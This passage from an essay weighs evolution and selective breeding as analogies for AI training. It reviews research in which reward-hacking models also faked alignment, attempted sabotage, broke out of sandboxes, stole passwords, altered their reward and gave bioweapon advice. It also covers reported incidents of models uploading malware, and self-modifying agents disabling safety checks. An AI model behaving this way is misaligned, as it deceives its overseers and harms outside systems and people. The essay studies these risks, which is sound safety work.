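Pope considers it a major advantage of AI training that a language model learns a concept of human welfare, which training can build on. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. Pope also argues that a goal is easier to teach when the data contain many examples of people pursuing it. Yudkowsky has proposed a test case in which an AI must copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replies that almost nobody has ever demonstrated this task, but there are many examples of people being helpful or obeying moral rules.

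Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system can predict friendly speech without becoming friendly, just as it can predict drunken speech without getting drunk. It can likewise know what people value without being motivated by it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* accepts this but argues that later training can connect the knowledge to behaviour. For example, developers have taught models to recognise when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently question it. Some models encourage the belief instead, so the connection is not reliable.

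Experiments support a more limited version of Pope's view, that text can change what a model tends to do even if it does not guarantee good motives. Tice and colleagues found this with writing about well-behaved AI. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports something similar for cheating. The training documents discussed the tendency of Claude, Anthropic's model, to exploit its reward, but did not demonstrate it. Some documents made Claude do this more often, and others less often. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

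Pope also points out that language models do not seem to pursue accurate text prediction as a goal. A model that is told it can influence its future training data chooses text that fits the role its prompt has given it, rather than simply text that is easy to predict. This makes an obsessive text predictor less likely. It also supports Hubinger and colleagues' basic point that a system need not pursue its training objective after training.

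Findings about systems that start with nothing are less informative about AI agents, because AI agents are trained on human text. Parasites arose in Tierra among programs that had no concept of harm or fairness, whereas an AI agent would bring both concepts to the same situation. The agents in Sugarscape and OpenLife ran on ordinary language models, so those findings do not have this weakness, but imitation of human text makes them harder to explain.

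### Developers choose which models to copy

Like Boudry, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI development to domestication, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and what to reward. Its example is dogs, which, compared with wolves, have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

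Gradient descent should do better still, according to the same essay, because it corrects unwanted behaviour directly, whereas a breeder must wait for a suitable variation. It also gives developers more control than parents have, because developers can change what is rewarded, while a child's brain may reward bullying or cheating even if the parents disapprove. Even so, according to the essay, tameness might not be enough. For example, superintelligent dogs might love their owners and still replace humanity with owners who played with them more.

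The findings from Tierra are less relevant to today's models because developers do the selecting. In this breeder scenario, a company can discard a model that behaves like a parasite, if it notices. The findings about falling towers, empty lists and the disabled detector still apply, since all three arose under human selection. Flattery is a larger example of the same problem. Users liked it, training reinforced it, and developers took time to recognise it as a fault.

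### Long tasks and reward seeking

Reinforcement learning on long tasks makes AI training more like the artificial life experiments, because it gives gradient descent less signal. If the only feedback is pass or fail, a task that the model completes half the time supplies at most 1 bit per attempt. A task it completes a tenth of the time supplies about 0.47 bits on average, since −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.47. The model may have written thousands of tokens, but the result does not show which of them led to success. Selection on whole lives has the same difficulty, and it allows strategies that pass the test in the wrong way.

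Researchers can now study the effects directly. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that even poor evidence from trained models is much better than evidence from evolution. Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking and whether it leads to other misbehaviour.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage without being trained to. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the same effect outside a company's own training environments.

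Yudelson and Ivanov got a milder result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on new tasks with a different structure, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But the cheating generalized to little else except seeking reward where this was fairly easy. Part of the difference may be that Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning, without the information about cheating that MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied. The models and tasks also differed.

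In a larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It was also willing to alter its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward this. The version from before this training made no unauthorised attacks.

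The same model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader, so its fault was hard to find with ordinary tests. As with shielding, a tester has to create the situation in which the fault affects behaviour.

These results only partly fit the analogy with evolution. People did not come to want genetic fitness, but this model came to pursue something very close to the score its training increased. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the main failure was in outer alignment, because the score differed from what the developers wanted. The result also counts against Pope's claim that training on an objective almost never produces a system that aims at that objective.

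Reward-seeking, which OpenAI defines as forming a belief about what a grader rewards and acting on it, may not be rare. OpenAI reports that several leading models have reasoned about their graders during training without a special prompt. This definition doesn't distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that use it to protect another goal.

Qi and colleagues found no sign that their model sought to preserve itself or wanted reward after the current task. These findings fit together, because an agent that cares only about its score on the present task has little reason to prevent a shutdown afterwards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in operation and gain power, but warns that the argument often predicts little, because which option gives an agent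 more power may depend on what it ultimately wants. If future training gave models longer-lasting goals, the absence of self-preservation in Qi and colleagues' experiment would offer little reassurance.

Anthropic's models have also caused harm outside simulations. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* examines four cases from 2026 in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

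Anthropic found that the model had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real, but found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four cases. In a later simulation of the worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, though Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking in training a plausible contributor to recent incidents of this kind. So a model that pursues its assigned task too persistently can do serious damage without any goal of its own or any interest in survival.

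One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat on those tasks, but it is less likely to learn that it is a dishonest character. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects this to work for more capable models too, though perhaps not for extremely advanced ones. The remedy has no obvious counterpart in Tierra or the Okinawan simulations, because it depends on the model understanding the instruction.

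### Memory, self-modification and competition

Pope's argument against a sudden jump in ability depends on AI training having no equivalent of the arrival of culture, when learners began passing on what they had learned instead of losing it. Persistent memory is something like that equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the language models of 2024 to people with amnesia, who knew the world up to a certain date but could not remember yesterday's conversation. By contrast, an OpenLife agent keeps notes and rewrites its own instructions, although its model's weights stay the same.

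To find an evolution-like process, Pope advises looking for a part of the system that changes about a billion times more often than the outer process does. OpenLife's first agent originally woke every five minutes, so it could revise its notes about 26,000 times in the three months before a new model arrived. If 40,000 such agents shared what they learned, they would make about a billion revisions. One revision of a text file may teach an agent very little, so a billion revisions would not necessarily produce a jump in ability. But much of what determines an agent's behaviour could change between one round of safety testing and the next, so Shkolnikov's warning about drives that keep adapting after release applies even to a model with fixed weights.

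Self-modifying agents raise a different problem. Pope expects AI systems to speed up AI research but thinks that existing alignment methods would mostly keep working. In 2023 he listed eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expected no combination of them to fail catastrophically, though he recommended testing the combinations. The researchers who made those advances had not been trying to defeat the alignment methods, whereas a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine favours any change that raises the score, including one that disables a safety check. Pope considers it riskier for AI systems to refine their own training data, because repeated rounds could gradually move them away from human values.

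Competition among models can also bring back selection that no developer designed. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* argues that evolution is a physical process, not just an algorithm run on a computer. Companies retire some models and build on others, and users copy the agents and instructions that work for them. Selection can act through these choices even if every model learned by gradient descent.

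*The Selfish Machine* describes a scheme by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that ranks cases of natural selection from clear to marginal, using features such as how faithfully things copy themselves. Computer viruses are marginal because they spread but often do not mutate. Today's commercial models are also marginal, because people make the copies and deliberately design most of the changes. An agent that copied its memory and instructions to other machines, with small differences that affected how well the copies spread, would be a much clearer case. The findings from Tierra would apply to it more directly, even though it had learned from human text.
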